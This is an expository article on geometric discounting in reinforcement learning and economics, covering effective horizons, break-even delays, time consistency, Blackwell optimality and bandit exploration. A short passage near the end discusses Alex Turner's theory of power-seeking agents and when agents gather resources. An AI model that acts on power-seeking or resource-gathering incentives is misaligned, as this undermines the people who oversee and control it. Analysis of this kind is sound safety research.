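# Geometric discounting and long-term planning in artificial agents, with the case of expansion into space

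## What geometric discounting is and why agents are given it

Geometric discounting is a rule for comparing rewards that arrive at different times. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same number, the discount factor γ (gamma), which lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its full value, a reward two steps away for 81%, and a reward fifty steps away for about 0.5%. Economists often call the rule exponential discounting and apply it to saving and public investment. Designers of artificial agents use it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

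Geometric discounting affects long-term planning because the fixed percentage of value lost at each step compounds. An agent may therefore put effort into a modest payoff next week but none into an enormous one next century. Settling space is an extreme case, since the investment comes at the start and the resources arrive over thousands or millions of years.

### The agent, its return and its value

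*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes the usual model, in which an agent and its environment interact in cycles. In each cycle, the agent acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in every state the agent might be in.

The return is the total that the agent tries to make large. *Predicting Periodicity with Temporal Difference Learning*, a paper of 2018, gives the standard formula, in which R with a subscript is the reward at that step:

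G_t = R_(t+1) + γR_(t+2) + γ²R_(t+3) + …

The value of a state, under a given policy, is the return that the agent can expect from there on.

If one policy collects a reward of 3 immediately and nothing afterwards, and another collects nothing for two steps and then 4, the discount factor γ determines which has the higher return. The first policy's return is 3 for any γ. The second's is 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 at γ = 0.9, but only 0.64 × 4 = 2.56 at γ = 0.8. The two returns are equal at γ ≈ 0.866. Researchers call an agent with γ = 0 greedy or myopic because it counts only the next reward. At γ = 1, the return is the undiscounted sum of the rewards.

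Many texts on reinforcement learning call γ the discount rate, but in economics a discount rate is defined per unit of time. At a continuous discount rate a, a reward after time t has weight e^(−at). A rate of 5% a year corresponds to γ ≈ 0.951 if a step lasts a year, and to a γ extremely close to 1 if it lasts a second. The length of a step is therefore needed to convert a discount factor into a yearly rate, or to express in years an agent's effective horizon, the number of steps ahead that carry most of the weight.

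### Why designers discount

The plain sum of rewards works well enough for tasks that have a natural end, but it can be infinite for tasks that go on without limit. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an engineering college in Indiana, introduce discounting for this reason. An agent that earns 1 per step forever and an agent that earns 2 per step forever both have an infinite total, so we cannot rank them by their totals. With discounting at γ = 0.9, the totals are 10 and 20. A constant reward of R per step has a discounted total of R/(1 − γ), which is finite for every γ below 1.

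Comparing long-run average rewards instead would give the agent no reason to hurry. Hutter gives the example of an agent that receives nothing until it takes a certain action, and then receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k, where k is the cycle in which it acted. Waiting always raises the reward a little, so an agent with a known last cycle waits until then, and an agent with no last cycle waits forever and gets nothing, although it could have had a reward as close to 1 as it liked. Discounting removes the problem. At γ = 0.9, the weighted reward is 0.540 for acting in the third cycle, 0.547 in the fourth and 0.525 in the fifth, so the agent acts in the fourth.

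Discounting also makes values computable. The value V(s) of a state s obeys an equation that refers to the value of the state s′ that follows it:

V(s) = expected value of [reward + γV(s′)]

Under the best policy, the agent picks the action that makes the right-hand side largest. If rewards are bounded, the equation has only one bounded solution. Suppose V and W are both bounded solutions, and let D be the largest gap between their values at any state. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the rewards and leaves a gap of at most γD at every state. So D is at most γD, and since γ is below 1, D must be zero and V and W are the same.

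The same argument gives a way to find the solution. We start with any guess, put it into the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. For an agent that earns 1 per step at γ = 0.9, the guesses starting from zero run 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.439 towards the true value of 10, and they come within 0.1 of it after 44 rounds. This method is called value iteration. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis that accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, lists it among its planning methods. Without discounting, the procedure can fail. At γ = 1, the equation for the same agent is V = 1 + V, which has no solution. If the reward is zero, the equation becomes V = V, which every number solves.

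Both reasons are about mathematical convenience. They give a designer grounds for choosing some γ below 1, but have no bearing on whether later rewards matter less.

γ can also be read as the probability that an agent survives each step. An agent that does not discount, but whose existence ends after each reward with probability 1 − γ, receives the next reward for certain, the one after that with probability γ, and the one after that with probability γ². Its expected total reward is exactly the discounted return. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore behaves like one that weighs all rewards equally and faces a 1% chance of ending after each one, which gives it 100 rewards on average. The equivalence is exact only if the chance of ending stays constant. If the danger is high at first and falls later, the correct weights fall steeply and then more slowly, and no single γ reproduces them.

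### Plans that survive the passage of time

The remaining reason is that geometric discounting keeps an agent's preferences consistent over time. An agent that instead gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1 + t) is using a form of hyperbolic discounting, which is steep for short delays and shallow for long ones. Suppose this agent must choose between a reward of 10 on one day and 15 on the next.

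| Offer | Value with weight 1/(1 + t) | Value with γ = 0.9 per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 |
| 15 tomorrow | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| 10 in ten days | 0.91 | 3.49 |
| 15 in eleven days | 1.25 | 4.71 |

The hyperbolic agent takes 10 now over 15 tomorrow. When the same two rewards are ten and eleven days away, it prefers the 15. It keeps that preference until the day before the smaller reward is due, when the two are worth the same to it (5 each). On the day itself it takes the 10, though only the date has changed. Someone could exploit this by charging the agent a small fee today to swap the earlier reward for the later one, then charging it again on the tenth day to swap back, leaving it with its original reward and less money.

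The geometric agent in the last column values the 15 at 1.35 times the 10 at every delay. A more impatient agent with γ = 0.6 values it at 0.9 times the 10 at every delay, so it always takes the smaller reward. An agent prefers the 15 if its γ is above two-thirds and the 10 if its γ is below that. Either way, its preference stays the same as the day approaches, which is called time consistency.

Ramsey (1928) already made the core of the argument in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*. If a community discounted the next fifty years at a high rate and everything later at a low one, people in the 1920s would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the low rate, but people alive in 2000 would compare them at the high one. Ramsey held that successive generations share one system of preferences only if the discount rate is constant.

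The American economist Paul Samuelson gave the discounted sum its modern form in 1937. In passages that Fievet (2021) reproduces in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, Samuelson noted as an aside that a person who discounts at a constant rate makes the same spending decisions whether he plans once at the outset or afresh at every moment. Samuelson took the rate as constant "for simplicity", and he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone really maximizes such a sum. Fievet argues that Samuelson's real aim was to measure utility and that the theory of choice over time was a means to it. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, attribute the formula's success in economics to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest. They also report that experiments have contradicted virtually every assumption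 behind it in at least some situations.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a consumer who can reconsider a spending plan will keep to it. He credited Samuelson with an allusion to the problem and then worked it out in full. His consumer has a fixed stock to spend over a period and makes the best plan, giving each date a weight that depends only on how far away it is. Strotz showed that for the consumer to confirm the original plan at every later date, the weight must have the form k^t for some constant k, which is geometric discounting. He called this "the harmony case". Suppose that in 1956 the consumer divides spending between 1957 and 1958, which are one and two years away. In 1957 the same dates are zero and one year away. The division stays the same only if the ratio between the weights at one and two years equals the ratio between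 the weights at zero and one. Since this must hold for every pair of dates, the weight must shrink by the same factor each year.

The condition about distance is essential because non-geometric schedules can also keep plans stable if their weights are fixed to calendar dates. For example, a person may value champagne on a particular September day because it is a birthday, and Strotz noted that such a weight does not change as the date approaches.

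According to Strotz, people whose weights do not have this form can cope in two ways. They can bind their future selves, as he did by having a nine-month salary paid over twelve months, or they can reject every plan they foresee abandoning. He suspected that most people are born with weights that fall too steeply at first and learn to discount at a constant rate through upbringing. The designer of an artificial agent can program the constant rate directly.

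Cutting off the future at a fixed distance is no substitute for discounting. Programs for games such as chess often look a set number of moves ahead, and Hutter warns that this can produce agents that change their plans. In his waiting problem, an agent that looks only two cycles ahead, without discounting, always finds that acting in the next cycle would give slightly more reward than acting in this one. It never acts, because in every cycle it plans to act in the next.

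Consistency is a fairly weak requirement, though. An agent with γ = 0.01 is perfectly consistent, yet it ignores almost everything beyond the next step or two.

### Three things that share the name

Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and "time preference" only for preferring to have utility sooner. The two are easy to confuse because each of the following can lead to the same formula.

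Pure time preference is caring less about something only because it comes later. At a pure rate of 1% a year, a benefit a century away counts about 37% as much as the same benefit today, even if it is certain to arrive and nobody could invest anything in the meantime.

Discounting for risk is different, because a later benefit matters just as much if it comes but may not come. The Scottish economist John Rae observed in 1834 that sailors and soldiers spend freely, and he attributed this to the uncertainty of their lives. The economist Nicholas Stern applied the idea to humanity as a whole. He discounted future wellbeing only for an assumed 0.1% yearly risk of human extinction, as Beard and Kaczmarek report in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. At that rate, a benefit a century away keeps about 90% of its weight, and a benefit a thousand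 years away keeps about 37%. Beard and Kaczmarek add that the rate should include only background risk. If the decision at hand changes the chance of extinction, one has to count the whole future that would be lost.

The return forgone on other investments is a reason to discount future resources, but not the worth of later lives. At 5% interest, £61 today grows to about £100 in ten years, so a project that costs more than £61 now and pays £100 then is a poor use of money, even for someone who cares about both dates equally. Ramsey insisted that anyone who can lend at interest rate r is equally pleased with £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year, whatever rate he uses to discount enjoyment itself.

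Economists connect the two kinds of rate with a formula that grew out of Ramsey's work, r = δ + ηg, where r is the discount rate for consumption, δ is pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. With δ = 0, η = 1 and growth of 2% a year, r is 2%, so the discount rate for goods can be positive without any pure time preference.

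In an artificial agent, a single γ can stand for any of these, and a careless designer can count one of them twice. If the agent's model of its environment already includes a 1% chance of shutdown per step, and the designer also sets γ = 0.99 to allow for shutdown, each step of delay lowers the value the agent assigns to a reward by almost 2%. If the designer chose γ = 0.99 only to keep the sums finite, and there is no risk of shutdown, the agent still trades off early and late rewards just as an agent with a pure time preference of 1% per step would.

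### Whether pure time preference is defensible

Ramsey wrote that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". The philosopher Simon Caney has put the common objection this way, that when someone lives has no fundamental moral importance.

Beard and Kaczmarek defend a pure time preference for wellbeing, but they reject as absurd the view that present wellbeing is better in itself. They compare the present generation to a parent, who may do more for her own child than for a stranger without thinking that her child's wellbeing is worth more. They argue that the passage of time changes the relations between people. Later generations will probably be richer, special obligations weaken as relationships grow more remote, and earlier generations can influence later ones, but not the reverse.

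The philosopher Derek Parfit had objected to the argument that we may discount future people's wellbeing because they will be richer. He pointed out that some of them will be badly off, and argued that it would be wrong to discount their wellbeing because their contemporaries do well. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that rich people at that time will be better placed to help them than anyone is today. Andreas Mogensen defends the appeal to relationships, arguing that a generation may care more for its nearer descendants, but he concedes that what ultimately counts is distance in the family tree, not distance in time.

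A critic who shares Ramsey's position could accept much of this and still account for growth, kinship and risk separately, giving each its own weight. These considerations also don't obviously support discounting by the same percentage every year forever, as the geometric rule requires. Ramsey himself may have been less settled than his famous sentence suggests. Beard and Kaczmarek quote another remark of his, that the world will eventually cool, but so far in the future that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing".

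## Calculating how far ahead a discounting agent looks

A discount factor is hard to interpret on its own. An agent with γ = 0.999 looks about ten times as far ahead as one with γ = 0.99, though the two factors are nearly equal. Converting γ into a number of steps makes this difference clear, but different methods of conversion give different answers for the same agent.

### Three measures of the horizon

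All the measures come from adding up the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. The weights after the first add up to γ times the total S, so S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1 − γ). The weights after the first h are γ^h, γ^(h+1) and so on, which add up to γ^h S, so the share of the total weight beyond the first h rewards is γ^h.

The half-life is the delay h at which γ^h equals one half, so h = ln 2 / ln(1/γ). A reward delayed by one half-life counts half as much as an immediate one, and half of the total weight falls on rewards delayed longer than that. Hutter defines the effective horizon by the share of weight that remains beyond it, and under geometric discounting it equals the half-life. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long past outcomes continue to influence an agent.

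The quasi-horizon, also Hutter's term, is the total weight divided by the weight of the next reward, and it equals 1/(1 − γ). It is the number of rewards at full weight that would add up to the same total. Many researchers use it as a rule of thumb, and some call it the effective horizon. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026), for example, describes an agent with γ = 0.99 as taking about 100 future steps into account. But 0.99^100 is about 0.37, so more than a third of the weight lies beyond those 100 steps.

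*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses a stricter measure, the ε-effective horizon, which is the smallest number of steps beyond which at most a share ε of the weight remains. Solving γ^h = ε gives h = log ε / log γ, rounded up to a whole step. The analyst chooses ε, and at ε = 1% the horizon covers at least 99% of the weight.

| γ | Half-life (steps) | 1/(1 − γ) (steps) | 1% horizon (steps) |
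|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 459 |
| 0.997 | 231 | 333 | 1,533 |
| 0.9997 | 2,310 | 3,333 | 15,349 |

When γ is close to 1, the half-life is about 0.69/(1 − γ) and the 1% horizon is about 4.6/(1 − γ). Dividing 1 − γ by ten therefore makes both about ten times as long.

These formulas agree with the table in Hutter's paper. The paper's introduction gives the horizon as ln(1/γ), which must be a slip, because that expression is only about 0.05 of a step at γ = 0.95 and shrinks as the agent becomes more patient.

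### From steps to clock time

We convert a horizon to seconds or years by multiplying the number of steps by the length of a step. Modayil, White and Sutton (2011), in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, did this for a small wheeled robot that took a sensor reading and acted about every 0.1 seconds. As the robot followed the walls of a pen, it learned to predict discounted sums of its future sensor readings, which took the place of rewards. The researchers used γ = 0, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9875. The corresponding values of 1/(1 − γ) are 1, 5, 20 and 80 steps, or about 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds. The robot's 8-second prediction for a light sensor rose before the robot reached a lamp at one edge of the pen.

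At γ = 0.95, the horizon 1/(1 − γ) is 20 steps, which is 2 seconds for an agent that acts ten times a second and 20 years for one that acts once a year. The half-life is about 13.5 steps, or 1.35 seconds for the first agent and 13.5 years for the second. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) converts steps to time in the same way for a game-playing system, multiplying 1/(1 − γ) by the 0.133 seconds of game time in each step.

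A designer who changes how often an agent acts must therefore change γ to keep the horizon the same. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* describes engine controllers that acted at different intervals in different experiments. Each was given the same window of physical time by setting 1/(1 − γ) equal to the length of the window divided by the interval between actions. With a window of 10 seconds, an agent that acts every 0.1 seconds needs γ = 0.99, and one that acts every 0.5 seconds needs γ = 0.95.

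A discount factor close to 1 can still make an agent short-sighted if the agent acts quickly. At ten actions a second, γ = 0.9997 gives a half-life of less than four minutes. A day contains 864,000 steps, so a one-day delay divides a reward's weight by more than 10^112. To discount at only 1% a year, which gives a half-life of 69 years, the same agent would need a γ within about 3 parts in 100 billion of 1.

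### When a later reward is worth the wait

Horizons describe how the weight is spread over time, but an agent's choices also depend on how large the rewards are. Suppose an agent can have a reward r now or a larger reward R after n steps, and nothing else differs between the options. The later reward is worth γ^n R today. The agent waits if γ^n R is greater than r, which is the same as

R/r > γ^(−n)

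Taking logarithms and solving for n gives the break-even delay, the longest wait at which the later reward is still worth as much as the earlier one:

n = ln(R/r) / ln(1/γ)

| R/r | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 steps | 13.5 steps | 69 steps | 2,310 steps |
| 100 | 44 steps | 90 steps | 458 steps | 15,348 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 131 steps | 269 steps | 1,375 steps | 46,045 steps |

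At γ = 0.95, the agent waits up to 13 steps to double its reward and up to 269 steps for a reward a million times as large. A greedy agent, with γ = 0, would not wait even one step for either. The agent with γ = 0.95 gives some weight to rewards at any distance, so if a delay is longer than the break-even delay, a large enough increase in R will make it wait.

But the required increase grows exponentially with the delay. At γ = 0.95, each extra factor of ten in the prize makes the agent willing to wait another 45 steps, whether the prize grows from 10 to 100 or from 100,000 to a million. To make the agent wait twice as long, we have to square the ratio of the later prize to the immediate one. Changing γ has a much larger effect. An agent with γ = 0.99 will wait 1,375 steps for a prize a million times as large as the immediate one, but an agent with γ = 0.95 would wait that long only if the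 later prize were about 4 × 10^30 times as large as the immediate one.

A designer can also solve the rule for the γ above which an agent will wait, which is (r/R)^(1/n). Waiting 1,000 steps for a prize 100 times as large requires a γ above 0.9954, while waiting one step for a prize twice as large requires only a γ above 0.5. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates such thresholds with small environments in which the agent chooses between two branches. In one of these environments, the preferred branch changes at γ = 0.5.

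Another of its examples has no single threshold, because a loss follows the prize. The right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, so its return is 50γ − 50γ². This is 4.5 at γ = 0.1, 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and 4.5 again at γ = 0.9. If the other branch gave a single immediate reward of 8, the agent would go right only for γ between 0.2 and 0.8. Below 0.2 it discounts the 50 too heavily, and above 0.8 the later loss cancels too much of the 50. Raising γ can therefore make an agent less willing to pursue a delayed prize.

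When sacrifices or rewards continue over time, we compare their discounted sums. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 must give up 1 at every step until it receives a single reward of 100. The sacrifice over n steps is worth (1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ), so the break-even delay is ln(1 + 100(1 − γ)) / ln(1/γ), or about 35 steps, compared with 90 when the agent gave up only one reward. A lasting reward lengthens the delay the agent will accept. A reward of 1 per step forever is worth 20 when it begins, so the same agent will give up 1 now for a stream that starts up to 58 steps later.

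### The claim that γ = 0.95 means about 20 cycles

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter proposed a general measure of machine intelligence and considered whether to include geometric discounting in it. They stated that an agent with γ = 0.95 "will not plan further than about 20 cycles ahead", and equated its effective horizon with 1/(1 − γ). Hutter had given a range of about 10 to 20 cycles the year before.

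The claim is wrong as a rule about choices. At a delay of 20 cycles the weight is 0.36, so the agent prefers a reward of 3 after 20 cycles to a reward of 1 now. In their own numerical example, Legg and Hutter calculate that a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is 10 cycles away and just over 0.004 if it is 100 cycles away. An agent would therefore choose the reward 100 cycles away over an immediate reward of 0.004.

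The claim fails even though the framework restricts rewards to the range from 0 to 1, because the ratio between two rewards in that range can be arbitrarily large. A reward of 1 is worth more than an immediate reward of 0.001 at delays of up to 134 cycles. If the alternative gives no reward, the reward of 1 is worth more at any delay. At a delay of 500 cycles, its present value is still positive, at about 7 × 10^−12, and an agent that can calculate the consequences will plan for it.

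The figure of 20 is a better guide when rewards are similar in size at every step. If an agent with γ = 0.95 earns the same amount at each step, the first 20 steps supply 64% of the total discounted value. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) states the usual idea more cautiously, describing the neglected rewards as "far beyond" the effective horizon. But even 200 steps away, ten times this agent's horizon, a reward about 29,000 times as large as the immediate one would be worth waiting for.

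An agent may not wait for a larger reward even if its horizon is longer than the delay. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly starts earning 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles, the explorer has collected 36 and the other agent about 90. After 1,000 cycles, the explorer is ahead by 936 to 900.

We can calculate which values of γ make exploring worthwhile. If we scale the weights to add up to 1, a steady reward of 0.9 per cycle is worth 0.9. Exploring is worth 0.2(1 − γ^80) + γ^80, which simplifies to 0.2 + 0.8γ^80. This exceeds 0.9 only if γ^80 is above 0.875, so γ must be above about 0.9983. At γ = 0.99, the quasi-horizon of 100 cycles is longer than the 80 cycles of exploring, but exploring is worth only 0.56. Exploring gives up 0.7 per cycle for 80 cycles to gain 0.1 per cycle afterwards,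 so it is worthwhile only if the quasi-horizon is longer than about 600 cycles.

Legg and Hutter's broader objection to geometric discounting still holds after these corrections. They argue that for every horizon, some task needs a longer one. The break-even rule confirms this, because for any γ below 1, the agent will choose a smaller reward now over a larger one that is far enough away.

Their illustration is less clear. They write that a horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. A horizon of 5 corresponds to γ = 0.8. An agent with that discount factor that gets 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and can work out every line of play, still chooses a forced win in 60 moves over a draw. It does become reckless, preferring an even chance of winning immediately to a certain win four moves later, which it values at 0.41. Failing to find the 60-move win is a separate problem, which affects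 a program that examines only the next five moves.

### Discounting and limited search depth

An agent may ignore a distant reward because it gives the reward little weight or because it cannot calculate that far ahead. "Farsighted" can refer to either the weighting or the ability to calculate. A reader of *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, suggested in the comments that an agent seeks out powerful states only up to the limit of its farsightedness. Turner replied that he used the word to refer to the discount factor, γ, and that his theorems assume an agent that computes the best policy for its γ. He distinguished this from the more intuitive idea of an agent that can only work out policies within a certain number of steps of its current state.

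Under geometric discounting, a state's value falls with its distance from the reward but never reaches zero, although a computer may round it to zero. In standard double-precision arithmetic, this happens to 0.95^n after about 14,500 steps. Errors in an agent's estimates can hide a distant reward long before that.

An agent that searches 20 steps ahead without discounting, and ignores everything further away, behaves differently from an agent that can search any distance but has γ = 0.95. Suppose each can take a reward of 1 now or wait for a later one.

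| Later reward | Searches 20 steps, no discounting | Unlimited search, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 after 20 steps | Waits | Takes the 1 (the 2 is worth 0.72) |
| 5 after 30 steps | Takes the 1 | Waits (the 5 is worth 1.07) |
| 1,000,000 after 30 steps | Takes the 1 | Waits |

Neither agent is more patient in every case. The table also suggests two ways to tell them apart by their behavior. Increasing a prize that lies beyond the search limit has no effect on the search-limited agent, which cannot find it, but a large enough increase changes the discounting agent's choice. Extra computing power lets the search-limited agent look further ahead, but it doesn't change the discounting agent's break-even delay, which depends on γ.

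A chess program with little computing power often grabs material and falls for sacrifices because the refutation of its move lies outside the small part of the game that it examined. People often mistake this for discounting, but the standard scoring in chess gives a win in 5 moves the same value as a win in 50.

Most such programs apply an evaluation function at the edge of their search to estimate how good the position is for the rest of the game. The quality of this estimate can matter more than the depth of the search. An agent that has an exact value for every state needs to look only one step ahead, because the value already includes everything that follows. A poor estimate makes even an agent with no discounting short-sighted. For example, someone who judged a course of study only by how enjoyable the coming year would be might not enrol, however much they cared about their later career.

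The chess engine Leela plays well but tends to drag out games it has already won. In *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly*, a thread on a chess programmers' forum, one user pointed out that a win scores one point however many moves it takes. He argued that Leela would learn to finish sooner if a win in 100 moves scored 1, a win in 90 moves 1.1 and a win in 80 moves 1.2. A discount factor would create a similar incentive. At γ = 0.99 per move, a win in 5 moves is worth about 0.95 and a win in 50 moves about 0.61.

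Discounting and search depth are separate, but a designer can use the discount factor to work out how deep a search needs to go. Leike proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the weights are scaled to add up to 1, cutting off the calculation at the ε-effective horizon changes a policy's value by at most ε. At γ = 0.95, a search of 90 steps is enough to get within 0.01 of the true value. That is still far too deep for exhaustive search, because even with only two possible actions at each step there are about 10^27 sequences to check. This is one reason agents rely on estimated values.

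The guarantee limits the error in the value, but a small error can still lead to the wrong choice if most rewards are tiny. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 normally earns one-millionth of a point per step, and a prize of 1 lies 150 steps away. On the scaled measure, the ordinary income is worth 0.000001 in total and the prize about 0.000023. A search that stops after 90 steps satisfies the bound, since both figures are far below 0.01, but it misses a prize worth about 23 times the ordinary income. The agent would prefer the prize to that income at delays of up to about 211 steps, so a designer who wants the agent to act on its own preferences would have to extend the search well beyond the 1% horizon.

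The two limits also have different effects on whether an agent gathers resources. In his reply, Turner agreed that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent that can only work out its next few steps, because resources tend to be useful whatever comes later. That reason is much weaker for an agent that can foresee the later uses of its resources but discounts them steeply. It will gather resources only if their discounted benefits outweigh what it must give up now.

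## Testing whether the horizon is too short, and what can replace geometric discounting

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step. It can continue like this forever, or it can invest, earning nothing for n steps, perhaps while it builds something, and then 2 per step forever. Continuing is worth 1/(1 − γ) and investing is worth 2γ^n/(1 − γ). The agent therefore invests only if γ^n is at least 1/2, meaning that n is no greater than the half-life of its discounting.

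At γ = 0.95 the half-life is 13.5 steps. If the investment takes 20 steps, carrying on has a discounted value of 20 and investing has a discounted value of only 14.3, so the agent refuses to invest. If the offer stays open, the agent faces the same comparison at every later step and never invests. In total undiscounted reward, investing would catch up with carrying on after 40 steps, and after 1,000 steps it would have earned 1,960, compared with 1,000 for carrying on. An agent with γ above about 0.966 would invest at once.

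The agent with γ = 0.95 is correct by its own standard when it refuses the investment. More computing power or a better model of the world would not change its decision, because it already predicts the investment's return exactly. Whether the refusal is a fault depends on why the designer chose 0.95. If the agent really has a 5% chance of ending after each step, it has only a 36% chance of surviving 20 steps, and refusing gives it the larger expected total. If the designer chose 0.95 only to keep the sums finite, the refusal is an unintended side effect.

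### Blackwell optimality

To test whether a decision depends on impatience, we can compute the best policy at the agent's own γ and at higher values. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every γ between some threshold and 1. In the investment problem with n = 20, investing at once is Blackwell optimal because it is best for every γ between 0.966 and 1. The agent with γ = 0.95 follows a different policy, so its horizon is too short by this test.

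If a problem has finitely many states and actions, and the agent can observe the current state, a Blackwell-optimal policy always exists. For each γ, at least one best policy assigns a fixed action to each state, and there are finitely many policies of this kind. The value of each is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so any two values are either equal for every γ or switch order finitely many times as γ rises. After the last switch, the ranking stays the same as γ approaches 1.

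The test can fail if the number of states is infinite. In Hutter's waiting problem, an agent that acts in cycle k receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k, and waiting one more cycle is worthwhile as long as k is below 1/√(1 − γ). The best cycle in which to act is the 4th at γ = 0.9 and the 32nd at γ = 0.999, and it gets later without limit as γ approaches 1. No policy stays best, and in the limit the agent waits forever and receives nothing. Hutter therefore warns that the limit γ → 1 can produce very poor behavior, and that a designer may have to fix some γ below 1 in advance without a clear rule for choosing it.

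Even where the test works, the γ it requires depends on the task. An investment that takes 200 steps requires a γ above 0.9965, and one that takes 2,000 steps requires a γ above 0.99965. A designer who knows the task can choose γ accordingly, but no γ is high enough for an agent meant to handle any task because, as Hutter points out, every fixed horizon is too short for some task.

### Settling on the worse arm of a bandit

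An agent with a short horizon will also give up less immediate reward in order to learn. The standard illustration is a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms, each of which pays out with a fixed probability that the agent may not know. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with probabilities for the possible payout rates, updates them correctly after each pull, and follows the plan with the highest expected discounted return. Hutter notes that for any γ below 1, such an agent can get stuck on an inferior arm.

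Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.6. The other gives a reward of 1 with a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, and the agent considers the two equally likely. With γ = 0.95, the uncertain arm is worth trying, because a success would make the higher rate much more likely. But each failure divides the odds of the higher rate by four. If the first two tries fail, the agent gives that rate a probability of 1/17, about 6%.

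At that point the agent has certainly given up on the uncertain arm. Even on the most favorable assumption, that one more pull would reveal the arm's true rate, trying it again would be worth only 0.593 with the weights scaled to add up to 1, while the safe arm is worth 0.6. The agent therefore stays with the safe arm, learns nothing more about the other one, and never has a reason to return. If the uncertain arm really pays 80% of the time, there is at least a 4% chance that this happens, and the agent then loses 0.2 per step on average forever.

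Raising γ lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. By the same calculation, at γ = 0.999 five failures at the start are certainly enough to make the agent give up, and a good arm fails five times in a row about 0.03% of the time. The agent reasons correctly throughout. It stops because another pull brings a definite loss now, and γ limits how much the later benefit can be worth.

Some failures to learn have nothing to do with the horizon. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) describes two environments in which the agent's first action determines whether it receives a reward of 1 or 0 at every step from then on. The action that leads to a reward of 1 in one environment leads to 0 in the other. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can only guess, however patient it is.

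### Average reward and fixed lifetimes

The simplest way to remove the horizon is to maximize the average reward per step over the long run. Investing gives an average of 2 and carrying on gives an average of 1, so such an agent prefers investing whether the investment takes 20 steps or a billion.

But any finite delay or loss has no effect on a long-run average. Investing now and investing after a million steps both give an average of 2, so the agent has no reason to start now. In the extreme case, Hutter's agent postpones its payoff forever. Blackwell optimality rules out delaying the investment, because investing now is strictly better than investing later for every γ above 0.966.

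The long-run average may also not exist. Hutter gives the example of a single reward of 1, followed by two rewards of 0, four of 1, eight of 0, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The average so far climbs towards 2/3 during each run of ones and falls towards 1/3 during each run of zeros. Because it never converges, the criterion assigns this sequence no value.

A designer can avoid both problems by fixing the step at which the agent's life ends and adding up all rewards until then. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) takes this approach and notes that the agent is presumably retired afterwards. Such an agent accepts the 20-step investment as long as more than 40 steps remain. It has no reason to put off a good investment indefinitely. However, the designer has to know the agent's lifetime in advance, and near the end the agent ignores everything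 that happens after its retirement.

### Is geometric discounting the only consistent kind?

Any replacement for geometric discounting should ideally keep the agent from reversing its plans as time passes, as the hyperbolic agent did with its rewards of 10 and 15. If a reward's weight depends only on how far away it is, geometric discounting is the only form that prevents such reversals, but other forms can prevent them if weights can depend on the date. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) uses the first definition when it states that exponential discounting is the only temporally consistent form.

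Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, proved a condition that covers both cases. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a positive constant α_k such that

d(k, t) = α_k · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

The condition is sufficient because multiplying all the remaining weights by the same positive number does not change which plan is best. It is also necessary. If the ratio between the weights of two future dates changed between step 1 and step k, we could choose the size of a reward on each date so that the agent would prefer one reward at step 1 and the other at step k.

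Strotz found that when the weight on a reward depends only on its delay, geometric discounting is the only kind that keeps an agent's plans consistent over time. An agent that instead assigns weights to fixed dates can use any weights and stay consistent, as long as it doesn't change them.

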